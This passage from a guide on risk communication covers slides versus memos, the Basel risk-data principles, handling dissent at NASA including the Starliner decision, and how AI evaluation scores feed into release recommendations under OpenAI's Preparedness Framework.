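
Baker, Goodboy and colleagues (2018), in *Does teaching with PowerPoint increase students' learning?*, combined 48 studies from schools and universities and found no overall difference in learning between PowerPoint lessons and traditional ones. This is hard to reconcile with Tufte's claim that the software is inherently defective, though a teacher, unlike someone giving a briefing, usually knows the right answer.

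Kernbach, Eppler and Bresciani (2015), in *The Use of Visualization in the Communication of Business Strategies*, showed 76 managers a company's strategy as either a bulleted list or one of two kinds of diagram with the same words. Managers who saw a diagram paid more attention, remembered more and agreed more with the strategy than those who saw the list, but they didn't understand it any better. A risk committee should be wary of a format that increases agreement without improving understanding.

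None of these studies compared slides with a memo that everyone reads before the discussion, or tested whether an audience noticed a serious flaw in a safety analysis. A company could run such a test cheaply by giving half its managers the Boeing slide and half a written version, then asking each manager whether to order the images. Wadler asked students to rewrite the slide but didn't test their versions on readers.

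### Amazon's six-page memos

Amazon is the best-known company to give up slides. In his letter to shareholders for 2017, Jeff Bezos, then its chief executive, wrote that teams write narrative memos of up to six pages, which everyone at the meeting reads in silence before the discussion starts. Bezos admitted that the quality varied widely. He thought a great memo might take a week or more, because its writers had to revise it, ask colleagues to improve it, and leave it for a couple of days before editing it again.

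In a 2004 e-mail to his senior managers, Jeff Bezos argued that writing a narrative makes people work out which points matter most and how they are related, while slides let them skip both. The Boeing slide, for example, lists "Crater overpredicted penetration" and "outside of test database" as separate points, several lines apart. A paragraph would probably have needed a "but" between them, and that contrast is the most important part of the message.

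Reading in silence also ensures that everyone has read the paper and prevents the most senior person from interrupting near the start. Directors can reread a sentence if they need to, which they can't do with a spoken presentation.

Written memos have drawbacks, though. Fluent writers can make weak evidence sound convincing, and good analysts who write badly may lose arguments they should win. Many emergencies also don't allow a week for drafting. Columbia's engineers had exactly a week between the discovery of the strike and their briefing, and they needed it for the analysis.

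Bezos gave no measurements, and there appears to be no published trial of Amazon's method. The company's success is weak evidence for the method, because Amazon differs from its rivals in many other ways. The case for the memo rests mainly on the argument about connecting words and on the advantages of having time to read.

### The slide as a memo

Columbia's engineers could have written this on the morning of 24 January, using only what they knew then:

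> We ask you to request military images of Columbia's left wing today, because we don't yet know whether the shuttle can land safely. Our model predicted that the foam would cut through a heat tile. We think this overstates the damage, because the model overstated damage in tests and ignores the tile's stronger lower layer. But the tests used pieces of 3 cubic inches or less, and this piece may have been 640 times as large. The foam may also have hit the carbon panels on the wing's front edge, and nobody has tested them against foam of this size. A hole in either place could let in enough heat to destroy the shuttle. Taking the images would interrupt some experiments. If the military can't help, the crew could inspect the wing on a spacewalk.

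Unlike on the slide, in the memo the team makes a request, covers the panels and admits that it doesn't know the answer. Glover's bullet points show that a slide could have done most of this too. The memo's main advantage is that someone who missed the briefing could follow the reasoning. But Ham might still have refused the request, since she had already read Austin's warning and believed nothing could be done about serious damage.

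### Choosing by task

| Task | Best form | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Make a decision that depends on several linked reasons | Memo of one to six pages, which everyone reads before the discussion | Slow to write well, and good prose can disguise weak evidence |
| Show a film, photograph or graph | Slide with a full sentence as its title | People may remember the picture and forget its limits |
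| Give an urgent warning | Phone call, followed at once by a written paragraph | The listener may pass on only the conclusion |
| Let other specialists check the analysis | Technical report with data, methods and assumptions | Few managers will read it |

Many decisions need more than one format. The film of the foam strike belonged on a screen, the Crater analysis in a technical report, and the request for images in a memo that referred to both. Using one set of slides for all three is a mistake, because the slides will have too much text to read on a screen and still lack the detail a specialist needs.

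For the memo, or for the paragraph that follows an urgent call, this template is usually enough:

> **Decision:** We ask you to choose between … and … by …
> **Answer:** We advise … / We don't yet know, and we need … to find out.
> **Strongest evidence:** We found … when we tested … under these conditions: …
> **Main doubt:** This could be wrong because … If so, the result would be …
> **Alternatives:** You could also … It would cost … and would tell us …

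Each line can go wrong in a recognisable way. If the writer can't fill in the decision, the paper is probably for information only and may not need a meeting. An answer that begins "the data indicate" often hides the fact that nobody has made a recommendation. Evidence given without its conditions can mislead readers about whether it applies, as happened with the Crater results. A main doubt that couldn't change the answer, such as a minor rounding error, doesn't help readers decide. If the only alternative is to do nothing, someone should ask who has checked for others, because Columbia's managers assumed the crew couldn't be saved and didn't ask anyone to look for a way.

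Whoever passes a message up to the next level of management should forward the writer's own text, not a summary. McCormack had three minutes with the Mission Management Team, and he could have read the memo above aloud in about one minute.

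## Keeping board risk reports accurate: the Basel principles

A well-written memo can still mislead a board if its figures are wrong. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many banks couldn't quickly add up what they stood to lose, because their computer systems weren't designed to combine records from different departments and subsidiaries. A bank might have lent to the same company from three countries without anyone knowing the total.

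The Basel Committee, whose capital rules made VaR important, concluded that weak data had stopped some banks from managing their risks properly. It responded with *Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2013), which bankers call BCBS 239 after its publication number. "Risk data aggregation" means defining, gathering and combining data so that a bank can compare its risks with the amount it is willing to take.

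### Eleven principles for banks, three for supervisors

Eleven of the 14 principles are for banks. Two concern governance and computer systems, four concern gathering and combining data, and five concern the reports themselves. The other three are for supervisors, who should check that banks comply, make them fix any problems, and cooperate with supervisors in other countries.

The Committee wrote the principles for banks whose failure could damage the financial system. Banks on the global list of such institutions by November 2012 had until January 2016 to comply, and banks added later had three years from the date they were added. The Committee also urged national supervisors to apply the principles to banks that matter mainly to their country's economy. But its decisions have no legal force, and some countries never wrote the principles into their rules.

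### What the board should receive and ask for

| Reporting principle | What the bank must do | What it means for the board |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Check reports against the underlying data, and list and explain errors | Directors can rely on the figures, but should know their limitations |
| Comprehensiveness | Cover all significant risks, compare them with limits, and look ahead | Directors can see where losses might concentrate and whether agreed measures are on schedule |
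| Clarity and usefulness | Write for the reader, with more interpretation at higher levels | The board decides what it needs and objects when it doesn't get it |
| Frequency | Report more often when a risk can change quickly, and in a crisis | The board sets how often it receives reports |
| Distribution | Get reports to the right people promptly while keeping them confidential | Directors should expect the bank to check that reports reach them in time |

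In the accuracy principle, the Committee recognised that results from models and stress tests are approximations, and it wanted banks to decide how reliable they must be. But it didn't ask banks to print a range beside each estimate, so a report can match its source data perfectly without showing directors how uncertain its forecasts are.

The comprehensiveness principle allows a bank to leave something out only if including it wouldn't have changed the reader's decision. UBS's reports before the crisis, which omitted $50 billion of mortgage securities, would have failed this test.

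The board's duty to object is the most unusual part. Under the principles, directors must tell senior management when a report doesn't give them the right information, and whether it has the right balance of detail, numbers and explanation. A board that accepts a useless report for years is therefore partly to blame for it. However, a director can easily see that a report is too long but not that it omits a subsidiary. The duty works only if managers also disclose what each report leaves out. A useful objection is specific:

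> The quarterly report lists our loans by department over 90 pages, but we can't tell from it what we would lose if one large customer failed. From next quarter, please show our ten largest customers across the whole group, with the limit for each. Please also state what the totals leave out and how old the data is.

### Tracing one figure to its sources

Suppose a report to a bank's board gives the bank's exposure to a builder called Halden as £405 million, against a limit of £500 million. The bank defines exposure as the sum of what Halden has borrowed, what it could still borrow under agreed credit lines, and what it owes on derivatives.

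An analyst can check the £405 million figure by tracing it back to the original records. The report took the figure from the group's risk system, which had added up three files, one each from the British loan department, the German subsidiary and the derivatives desk. Each file came from a local system, and each entry in that system came from a contract with Halden. This path from a reported figure to its source records is called data lineage.

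The contracts add up to £520 million, so the bank is over its limit. The analyst finds three errors:

| Source | Contracts | Figure used | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivatives desk | £70m | £45m | The latest file arrived late, so the system reused last week's |
| British loans | £280m | £250m | Someone subtracted a duplicate £30m loan by hand, after the department had already deleted it |
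| German subsidiary | £170m | £110m | It counts only what Halden has borrowed, leaving out a £60m unused credit line |
| Total | £520m | £405m | |

Any one of these errors would have hidden the breach, since even the smallest, the late file, takes the total down to £495 million.

Each error needs a different check. The system can catch the late file by comparing its date with the due date. If that check fails, a figure identical to last week's, down to the penny, is a warning sign. To catch the manual correction, the bank should record every manual change with a reason, a second person's approval and an expiry date. Reconciliation, which means comparing two sets of figures and explaining the differences, would also catch it, because the accounts would show £30 million more in British loans than the risk report.

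To catch the German subsidiary's error, the bank needs a shared dictionary that defines "exposure" and someone independent who checks that each unit follows it. Reconciling loans with the accounts would not catch the error, because the accounts and the risk report both show the £110 million that Halden has borrowed from the subsidiary. A check for sudden changes would also miss it, because the subsidiary leaves out the credit line every month.

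Some banks already combine such checks. The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) describes a bank that holds departments to agreed delivery times for their files and uses an application to make and record corrections. The bank's committees review how often files arrive late and how often staff adjust figures by hand, and report serious problems to the chief risk officer.

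When staff can't fix an error before the meeting, the board paper should disclose it beside the figure. If only the derivatives file were late, the paper could read:

> Our exposure to Halden is about £495 million, against a limit of £500 million. This includes £45 million of derivatives, a figure that is a week old because the new file hasn't arrived. If that amount has risen by more than £5 million, we are over the limit. We will confirm by noon tomorrow, and advise no new lending to Halden until then.

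### Answering a question overnight

In a crisis, directors may want figures that regular reports weren't designed to include, such as the bank's total exposure to a particular country or industry. Under the principles, a bank should be able to produce such figures quickly, some within the day. In an emergency, the figures may be less accurate or complete than usual, but the bank must tell decision-makers where they fall short.

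Many banks have been slow to produce risk reports even in normal times. The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, found many cases in which a monthly report took 40 or more working days. At that pace, a board would receive the figures for March in late May. The ECB's *Guide on effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2024) warns that a bank generally can't react in time if a monthly or quarterly report takes more than 20 working days.

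The pandemic and other recent shocks exposed the same weakness. Some banks had to compile detailed reports by hand, and their staff might not have been able to keep this up in a longer crisis. One bank realised that its head office had mostly received totals and couldn't readily see the bank's exposure to individual customers and trading partners.

The Basel Committee's January 2026 newsletter, *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting*, says such reports are still "a significant hurdle for some banks" and suggests practising them in good times. A chief risk officer could do this by naming a country without warning and asking for the bank's total exposure there as of the previous evening. She should record how long the answer takes, how many figures staff enter by hand, and how much the total changes after a week of checking. If the first answer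 is £2.1 billion and the checked one is £2.6 billion, the board will know that a quick figure can be about a fifth too low.

### Two banks out of 31

In its November 2023 review, the Basel Committee reported that only two of 31 large banks fully complied with all the principles, based on supervisors' ratings from June 2022. No principle had full compliance from every bank. The previous review, published in 2020, found no fully compliant banks.

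The count of two fully compliant banks makes the banks look worse than they were. Supervisors rated each bank from 1 to 4 on each principle, and most ratings were 3 or 4. But a bank that needed only minor improvements on one principle got a 3 on it and didn't count as fully compliant. If banks earned the top rating 80 percent of the time, independently for each principle, only about three in 31 would earn it on all 11.

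The trend is more worrying, because average ratings for governance, timeliness and the accuracy of reports fell between 2019 and 2022. *After 13 Years, Compliance with the BCBS Risk Data Principles Is Incomplete* (Kutler, 2026) cites a calculation by the consultancy PwC that the overall average rose by only 0.03 points. However, supervisors may have been stricter in 2022, and the pandemic had revealed problems they hadn't known about.

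Banks tended to rate themselves more favourably than their supervisors did. Some had considered themselves fully compliant for years while running long programmes to repair their data. Most of these banks argued that the programmes covered more than the principles did.

The ECB has been more critical than the Basel Committee. It began a review of 25 banks in 2016 and found that none had fully followed the principles. In its 2024 guide, it called progress since then "generally insufficient". The guide sets minimum expectations in seven areas, starting with the responsibilities of boards and executives. The ECB wants one or two top executives to take charge of data governance, and directors to understand data well enough to question them. If a bank fails to improve, the ECB can impose penalties or higher capital requirements and, in severe cases, remove the directors or executives responsible.

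The ECB's *Supervisory priorities 2027-29* (2026), published on 19 November, still includes risk data and reporting. According to ABC Color's *El BCE advierte a bancos que el impacto de los conflictos tardará* (2026), the ECB expects banks to fix gaps in their risk data and reports by agreed deadlines and will take enforcement action if necessary. In 2026 it imposed new corrective measures on 78 banks, and trend's *EZB* lists risk data and reporting among the main shortcomings behind these measures. The number of new measures was about half the previous year's, but the ECB was also prioritising the most serious weaknesses, so the fall doesn't show that banks had improved.

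### Why the work is unfinished

Part of the reason is technical. Large banks run many old systems that define the same terms differently, and replacing one can affect dozens of others. In its January 2026 newsletter, the Basel Committee said that data lineage, the tracing of figures through a bank's systems, is still challenging. Old and scattered systems make tracing laborious, suitable software is hard to find, and the paths the figures take keep changing.

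The task has also grown because mergers and new products bring in new data, and because many banks have extended their programmes to financial and regulatory reports. A bank that met the standard in 2019 could therefore have fallen short by 2022 even if it was just as careful.

Incentives are a better explanation than technical difficulty for why banks' programmes were "often underfunded", as the Committee found, and why boards paid them too little attention. A bank has to pay for new systems now to avoid a loss that may never happen. The ECB notes that banks rarely keep systematic records of losses caused by poor data, so a director asked to approve the spending has little to compare it with. The Committee warned in 2013 that the work might slow down as memories of the crisis faded.

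Supervisors did little to change those incentives. By 2022 they were mostly sending follow-up letters or ordering independent reviews. They very rarely raised capital requirements or restricted a bank's business, even when the bank made little progress. The Committee has since recommended tougher measures.

### Did it become a data-systems exercise?

Kutler quotes a consultant who says banks have treated the principles as a "compliance checkbox", and others who say that many banks took shortcuts. Consultants sell help with compliance, so they have an interest in saying that banks have done it badly.

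The way the industry measures progress supports the criticism. The EDM Association's *BCBS 239 in Focus* (2026), a set of slides from a trade body for data managers, divides the principles for banks into 58 statements and promotes the association's own assessment model as a source of full or partial evidence for 33 of them. The slides call compliance "not the end goal", but a bank that collects evidence statement by statement can easily forget the people who read its reports. The examples of good practice in the Committee's 2023 review are mostly about data stores, dictionaries and oversight committees, and none describes a board that made a different decision as a result.

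The principles are not mainly to blame. The Committee wrote in 2013 that data alone doesn't guarantee that directors get the information they need, and it asked for explanations, recommendations and regular checks with readers. Banks and supervisors may have concentrated on systems because a missing dictionary is much easier to spot than a confusing report. Some of the work on systems was still necessary, because clearer writing would not have revealed that Halden was over its limit.

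There appears to be no good evidence that following the principles improves board decisions. The Committee's reviews rate compliance and don't examine what directors decided. The Committee said in 2013 that it believed the benefits would exceed the costs, and the ECB cites studies of the economic benefits by McKinsey and Deloitte, two firms that advise banks on such projects. Comparing the losses of banks with high and low ratings wouldn't show whether the principles improve decisions, because a well-run bank is likely to have better data and better judgment.

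Accurate data matters because directors can't act on a breach that their report hides. Even if the report shows the breach, they can still ignore or misread it. In the London Whale case, for example, a JPMorgan manager dismissed a figure that pointed to a huge loss.

A bank could gather better evidence itself by listing every figure it corrects after a board meeting. For each one, the company secretary would ask directors whether the correct figure would have changed their decision, which is the test in the principles for whether information can be left out. Directors may be reluctant to admit that it would have, but even a few admissions would help a board judge what better data is worth.

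### Using the same checks elsewhere

Most companies don't need a bank's data systems. The water-heater company has results for 30 valves, which fit on one sheet of paper. But several of the checks cost almost nothing, and they would work as well for the test results behind an AI release recommendation as for valves:

- Give each figure in a board paper a named owner and a reference to the records behind it. Someone outside the project should trace one or two figures back before each major decision.
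- Define the words that determine the count. If one laboratory records a valve that opens late as a pass and another records it as stuck, their results can't be added together.
- Record every result that someone changes or excludes, with the reason and a second person's approval.
- Print the date of the data beside the figure, along with anything missing.
- Practise answering an urgent question, such as which customers have valves from a faulty batch.
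- Ask directors once a year which parts of the report they use and what they can't find in it.

A laboratory has no accounts to reconcile its results with, but it can use purchase records. If the company bought 32 valves for the hard-water test and the report covers 30, someone should find out what happened to the other two. They may have been damaged in delivery, or they may have stuck during the test and been left out of the report.

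## Handling disagreement and bad news in the decision meeting

If two valves did go missing from the hard-water test, someone at the water-heater company probably knows why. An audit of the records might eventually reveal the reason, but it would be quicker if that person spoke up before the board voted. Research suggests that people often withhold bad news, even when it isn't their fault.

### Why people soften bad news

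The psychologists Sidney Rosen and Abraham Tesser named this reluctance the MUM effect, from "keeping mum about undesirable messages". In their experiment, reported in *On Reluctance to Communicate Undesirable Information* (1970), students had to tell another student that he had received a phone call. They usually told him if the call brought good news, but were more likely to mention only the call if the news was bad. They had not caused the news, and the other student had no power over them, so neither guilt nor fear of a boss can fully explain the effect.

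In *The Reluctance to Transmit Bad News* (1987), Bond and Anderson asked participants to tell someone how he had done on an intelligence test. Participants took longer to report a failure than a success when the test-taker could see them, but not when he couldn't. This suggests that people hesitate partly because they care how they look to others, and that they may report bad news more readily in writing. Dibble and Levine found a similar delay in *Breaking Good and Bad News* (2010).

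People have some reason to hesitate before delivering bad news. In *Shooting the Messenger* (2019), John, Blunden and Liu reported 11 experiments in which people tended to dislike whoever brought them bad news, even when the news was the result of a random draw.

An employee who brings bad news may also depend on the listener for promotion. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003), in *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, interviewed 40 employees, and 85 percent recalled at least one time when they had felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as negative or a troublemaker. The sample was small and one occasion was enough to count, so the study shows that silence is common but not how much information goes unreported.

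In *The Effects of Optimistic and Pessimistic Biasing on Software Project Status Reporting* (2007), by Snow, Keil and Wallace, project managers said they biased about 60 percent of their status reports, and the bias was twice as likely to be optimistic as pessimistic, so about 40 percent of reports were too optimistic. If a finding passes through three managers who each behave this way independently, the chance that at least one of them makes it sound better than it is comes to roughly 78 percent.

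### Ways to bring out dissent

A chair who suspects that people are holding back can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the proposal. *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making* (Schwenk, 1990) combined earlier experiments and found that people decided better with a devil's advocate than with an expert's advice alone. Many of the participants were students working on invented business cases.

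The weakness of appointing a devil's advocate is that everyone knows the advocate is playing a part. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared three versions of the role with someone who really disagreed. Students who faced the genuine dissenter came up with more and better solutions than those who faced any of the three advocates. In a companion study, a devil's advocate led people to think of more arguments for what they already believed.

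*Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey, 2002) reports an experiment closer to a boardroom, in which about 200 managers and other employees worked in groups on an investment decision. Groups that agreed from the start mostly asked for information that supported their choice. A devil's advocate reduced this bias, but having members who truly disagreed reduced it more. A chair can therefore help by making sure that people who already disagree are in the room.

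In a premortem, the group imagines that the project has already failed, and each member writes down why. This lets people voice doubts without seeming disloyal. Its inventor, the psychologist Gary Klein, claimed in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007) that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30 percent better at correctly identifying the reasons for it. But the 1989 experiment he cited, by Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, examined the number and kind of reasons people gave, not whether the reasons were correct. In a more direct test, Klein and two colleagues asked 178 people to assess a plan for a flu epidemic. A premortem lowered their confidence in the plan more than an ordinary critique or a list of pros and cons did. Lower confidence is useful if the group was overconfident, but the study didn't show that people judged the plan more accurately.

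The chair can also collect views in writing before anyone speaks, so that facts known to only some members reach the whole group. In *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making*, Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) reviewed 65 studies of groups whose members each knew different facts and had to combine them to identify the best option. These groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members all had every fact, because people mostly discussed what everyone already knew. Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt (2010) found, in *Knowing Others' Preferences Degrades the Quality of Group Decisions*, that people paid less attention to the facts once they had learned how others wanted to vote. The chair should therefore circulate everyone's facts and doubts, but not their votes.

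None of these experiments followed a real safety decision to its outcome. The evidence is strongest for including genuine dissenters. A written round takes almost no effort, especially if it uses the premortem question ("It's two years from now and this has gone badly wrong. What happened?"). A devil's advocate is a reasonable substitute when nobody present disagrees.

### NASA's formal dissent procedure

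Someone who speaks up and loses the argument may still believe the decision is dangerous. After the Columbia accident, the investigators recommended an independent technical authority at NASA. *Technical Authority and Formal Dissent* (Hyde, Trenkle and Leitner, 2023) describes the resulting system. Technical Authorities are specialists in engineering, safety or health. They have their own funding and their own line of authority up to the NASA Administrator, so they don't depend on the managers they may have to oppose.

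In its governance handbook, NASA (2020) gives anyone who faces a decision three choices: agree, disagree but fully support it, or raise a formal dissent. The third is for serious matters. An older training presentation, NASA's *Dissenting Opinion Process*, excludes complaints such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it." The procedure works like this:

1. The dissenter asks for NASA to record and resolve the disagreement formally, and notifies a Technical Authority, who guides her through the process.
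2. Both sides write down the facts they agree on. Each then adds its position, reasons and recommendation.
3. They present their views together to the next level of management, which decides.
4. If the dissenter is still dissatisfied, she can appeal one level at a time, as far as the Administrator. The director of a NASA centre can ask for a faster hearing at any level.
5. A manager who rejects a dissent that is still under appeal must explain why, both to the dissenter and to the managers above. The Technical Authority makes sure that someone documents the outcome.

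The joint presentation is the most valuable part of the procedure. Before Challenger's launch, two managers told their superior that Thiokol's concern was resolved, and nobody from Thiokol was there to disagree. The procedure would also have helped Rodney Rocha, who wrote an angry e-mail after a request for images of Columbia was refused but never sent it. It would have given him an official way to object.

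The dissenter needs a "clear and sound rationale", and Hyde and colleagues expect a well-supported, data-driven argument. These requirements keep out vague objections, but they can shift the burden of proof to the person with the least data. Columbia's engineers wanted pictures because they couldn't tell how bad the damage was. "Nobody has shown that this is safe" should count as a sound reason, provided the dissenter can say which evidence is missing.

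It is hard to say how often such procedures change decisions. NASA claims in a training presentation that numerous dissents have led to safety improvements. *Stifling Dissent*, a review of dissent channels in US government agencies by the watchdog group POGO, found few public success stories. Both may be right, since an agency has little reason to publicise a mistake it avoided.

### The Starliner decision

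On 5 June 2024 the astronauts Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams took off for the International Space Station in Starliner, a capsule built by Boeing. It was the first Starliner flight with people aboard, and NASA planned for it to last 8 to 14 days. Near the station, five of the capsule's thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost full control. They recovered four of the thrusters and docked safely.

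NASA then had to decide whether to bring the astronauts home in Starliner. Ground tests showed that a Teflon part in the thrusters swelled when it overheated, which restricted the flow of propellant. According to The Space Review's *Whither Starliner?* (2024), engineers couldn't predict how much the thrusters could fire on the way home before losing power. The alternative was to keep the astronauts on the station until early 2025 and bring them back in a SpaceX Dragon capsule.

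Leaders at Boeing and at NASA's Commercial Crew Program, which managed the contract, signalled that they expected to use Starliner, but others at NASA weren't convinced. According to a passage from NASA's later investigation, reprinted in *NASA Issues Investigative Report About Starliner Failure* (Roberto, 2026), staff from the space station programme and flight operations, along with the Technical Authorities, thought Commercial Crew's leaders undervalued or ignored their input. Many believed those leaders had made up their minds before hearing everyone. One interviewee recalled people asking, "Why bother?", and some stopped speaking up.

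The disagreement still reached the most senior decision-makers. The investigators wrote that it took a "governance intervention" to get more data analysed before the final decision. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, a group of outside experts who advise NASA and Congress, describes what may be the same episode in its *Annual Report 2024* (2025). In that account, a Boeing-led meeting assessed the data, and then a NASA-led board asked for further analysis.

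In August there were rumours of formal dissents over Starliner. Officials replied that NASA hadn't reached a position yet, so there was nothing to dissent from. This points to a gap in the procedure described in the slides by Hyde and colleagues. People can warn a Technical Authority about an impending decision, but they can't formally dissent until it has been made. For most of the summer, the Starliner dispute was about a decision that managers seemed to favour but hadn't made. On 24 August NASA's leaders decided to bring Starliner back empty, and officials described the decision as unanimous.

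The capsule landed safely in September, although another thruster failed on the way down. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel said that failure confirmed that the decision was wise. Steve Stich, who managed the Commercial Crew Program, said the crew would have been safe aboard. The outcome is weak evidence either way, because a sensible precaution can turn out to be unnecessary. The better argument for the decision is that in August nobody could say how high the risk might be, and the astronauts had another way home.

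### Two verdicts on the same summer

In January 2025, the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel praised NASA for demanding proof that the return was safe instead of making dissenters prove it was unsafe. The panel said the Technical Authorities had an appropriate voice but found some roles unclear.

By December the panel was much more critical. Clark (2025), in *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, reports that panel member Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut, thought the right approach was to rule Starliner out unless engineers learned how to stop the failures from recurring. Many people involved believed that NASA had instead tried to prove that Starliner was safe for the crew. The panel said that officially declaring a mishap or a "high visibility close call" soon after docking would have made it clearer who owned the risk and who had the authority to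 decide.

NASA published its investigation in February 2026, drawing on 66 interviews with people from line engineers to senior managers for its findings about the organisation. The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026) reports that some interviewees felt they had to show that the spacecraft was unsafe. Technical teams said they had too little time to study the data between meetings. The mission management team published no agendas, so people went to every meeting in case it was the one that decided how the crew would return. Interviewees described yelling, and the journalist Joey Roulette reports that one told investigators there was no clear path for resolving conflict between the teams.

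The investigators named three root causes: NASA's hands-off approach to the contract, Boeing's inadequate systems engineering, and a culture at the Commercial Crew Program in which people accepted more risk because they wanted two successful suppliers. NASA accepted the report and classified the flight as a Type A mishap, its most serious category, citing the loss of control and the cost.

Jared Isaacman, the NASA Administrator who released the report, is unlikely to have shaped its findings, although he had flown twice on SpaceX's rival capsule and was criticising decisions made before his time. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) reports that the investigators finished in November 2025, before he took office in December. A more serious limitation is that the interviews took place after everyone knew how the flight had ended.

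The two verdicts may be compatible. The panel had watched NASA's senior leaders closely, while the investigators also interviewed the engineers below them. Those leaders may have demanded proof of safety in August after weeks in which engineers thought they had to prove danger. If so, NASA had the right rule but did not tell enough people about it.

Starliner ended better than Challenger or Columbia, and the changes NASA made after Columbia probably helped. But caution was much easier because NASA could extend the crew's stay and bring them home on Dragon. The crew had also already completed the parts of the test that needed them aboard. The case doesn't show how NASA would handle dissent if listening to it meant giving up the mission.

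### Running the meeting

1. **State who must prove what.** The chair should write this at the top of the agenda. To check that people have understood it, she can ask, "If we still don't know by Friday, what will we do?" If one person says "launch" and another says "wait", they are working to different rules, as NASA's staff were in the summer of 2024.

2. **Hear specialists before senior managers.** The people who did the analysis should speak first, including anyone who disagrees with the recommendation, and they should stay until the decision. Once a senior manager has announced a preference, others may think the matter is closed. If the managers need a private discussion, as Thiokol's did, they should explain afterwards what changed their minds and let the specialists respond.

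3. **Poll each person by name.** "Does anyone disagree?" allows people to keep quiet, and on the Challenger call they did. But a spoken poll creates pressure too. In the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people asked to compare the lengths of lines went along with a unanimous wrong group about a third of the time, and much less often when they could write their answers. The chair should have everyone write down "go", "no go" or "don't know" with a reason, then read the answers out, starting with the most junior person. If several say only that they agree with the last speaker, the poll isn't working.

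4. **Restate the accepted risk.** The decision-maker should say in her own words what could happen, how likely it is and how good the evidence is, and a specialist should confirm or correct it. During Columbia's flight, Linda Ham did restate what she had heard, that there was no catastrophic damage, but the person who confirmed it was passing on other people's analysis. "The team is comfortable" is not a restatement, because it describes the team and not the danger.

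5. **Write the decision record before people leave.** It should include any dissent in the dissenter's own words, the conditions attached to the decision, and the events that would reopen it.

Suppose the water-heater company has now tested 60 valves in hard water and all of them opened. Its record might look like this:

| Entry | What the company writes |
|---|---|
| Decision | Full launch in March, approved by the board |
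| Burden of proof | The head of engineering had to show that fewer than one valve in 20 would stick in hard water after ten years. The 60 tests met this standard. |
| Risk accepted | For every 100,000 ten-year-old heaters, up to three dangerous pressure build-ups a year in hard-water homes, and up to four in soft-water homes, where we tested only 32 valves |
| Dissent | One engineer: "Some landlords keep heaters for 15 years. We have tested nothing older than ten and should wait until we have." |
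| Why we are going ahead | No heater we sell will reach that age for more than a decade, so we have time to test older valves and replace them if necessary. |
| Conditions | The head of engineering will test 60 valves aged to 15 years, and report to the board by December. |
| We reopen this if | Any of those valves sticks, a customer's valve sticks, or the supplier changes the design |

The engineer lost the vote but got the test she wanted. Someone has to watch for the events in the last row, so the company secretary should put them on the agenda of every risk committee meeting until the board removes them.

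### Slow decisions and mistaken dissent

A poll and a written record would add perhaps half an hour to a decision meeting. Hearing everyone out may still slow the decision, and NASA's safety chief, Russ DeLoach, admitted during the Starliner dispute that it may mean "we don't move very fast". NASA took 11 weeks from docking to decide, but it spent some of that time on thruster tests that it needed anyway. Confusion over who had the authority to decide and crowded meetings without agendas probably added to the delay.

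A formal route for dissent can save time. Hyde and colleagues call disagreements that drag on and distract a project "churn". They say it happens most often when managers have accepted a risk and people still strongly disagree, but nobody files a dissent that would force a resolution. They help run the procedure, so they may be inclined to see its benefits, but their explanation is plausible. Organisations can also set time limits. The NRC, America's nuclear regulator, has goals for how quickly it handles differing professional opinions and a rapid process for resolving them.

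Most dissenters may be wrong, so whether to investigate an objection depends on what the investigation costs and what loss it could prevent. When investigating an objection costs £50,000 and a correct one would prevent a £10 million accident, the company saves money on average if more than one objection in 200 is correct. By the same calculation, a ten-week delay that costs £2 million is justified only if the objection has at least a one-in-five chance of being correct.

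A chair who has heard a dissent and recorded it can overrule it without apology. If the dissenter raises the same argument again, the chair can ask whether any of the events in the record has happened. If none has and there is no new evidence, the decision stands.

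## Condensing AI evaluation results into a release recommendation

The engineer who voted against the water heater could name the exact test that would change her mind, because a relief valve has only one function. An AI model may help one customer with a school essay and another with an attack on a computer network, and nobody can list in advance everything people will ask of it. Companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, therefore run many automated tests before a release. The executives who decide on the release see a short report, sometimes little more than a one-word rating such as "High".

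An evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. A capability threshold is a predefined level of AI ability at which a company commits to stronger safeguards. Companies usually publish some of their evaluation results with the model, in a document called a system card. OpenAI reserves the right to redact or summarise what it publishes, so the public may not see everything the decision-makers saw.

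### From test scores to "High" or "Critical"

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company turns test results into a recommendation. It covers three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that speeds up AI research. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. Severe harm means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. In biology and chemistry, for example, a High model could give someone with only basic training meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical weapon.

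OpenAI can't ask novices to make weapons, so it tests the model on related skills, such as troubleshooting laboratory work. The tests are automated so that OpenAI can repeat them for every new model. For each test, it sets an indicative threshold in advance, which is a score suggesting that the model may have reached High or Critical. To imitate a determined attacker, OpenAI tests a version of the model that almost never refuses dangerous requests, using its strongest settings and the best software tools available. It still treats the result as a lower bound, because users may later find ways to draw out more of the model's abilities.

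Staff compile the scores in a Capabilities Report, which OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) says used to be called the Preparedness Scorecard. It goes to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI's own leaders from different departments. The group can:

- decide that the model has crossed a threshold, and recommend safeguards;
- decide that it hasn't, and recommend no further action;
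- ask for a "deep dive", such as an attack by human experts, a laboratory study or an assessment by outside testers.

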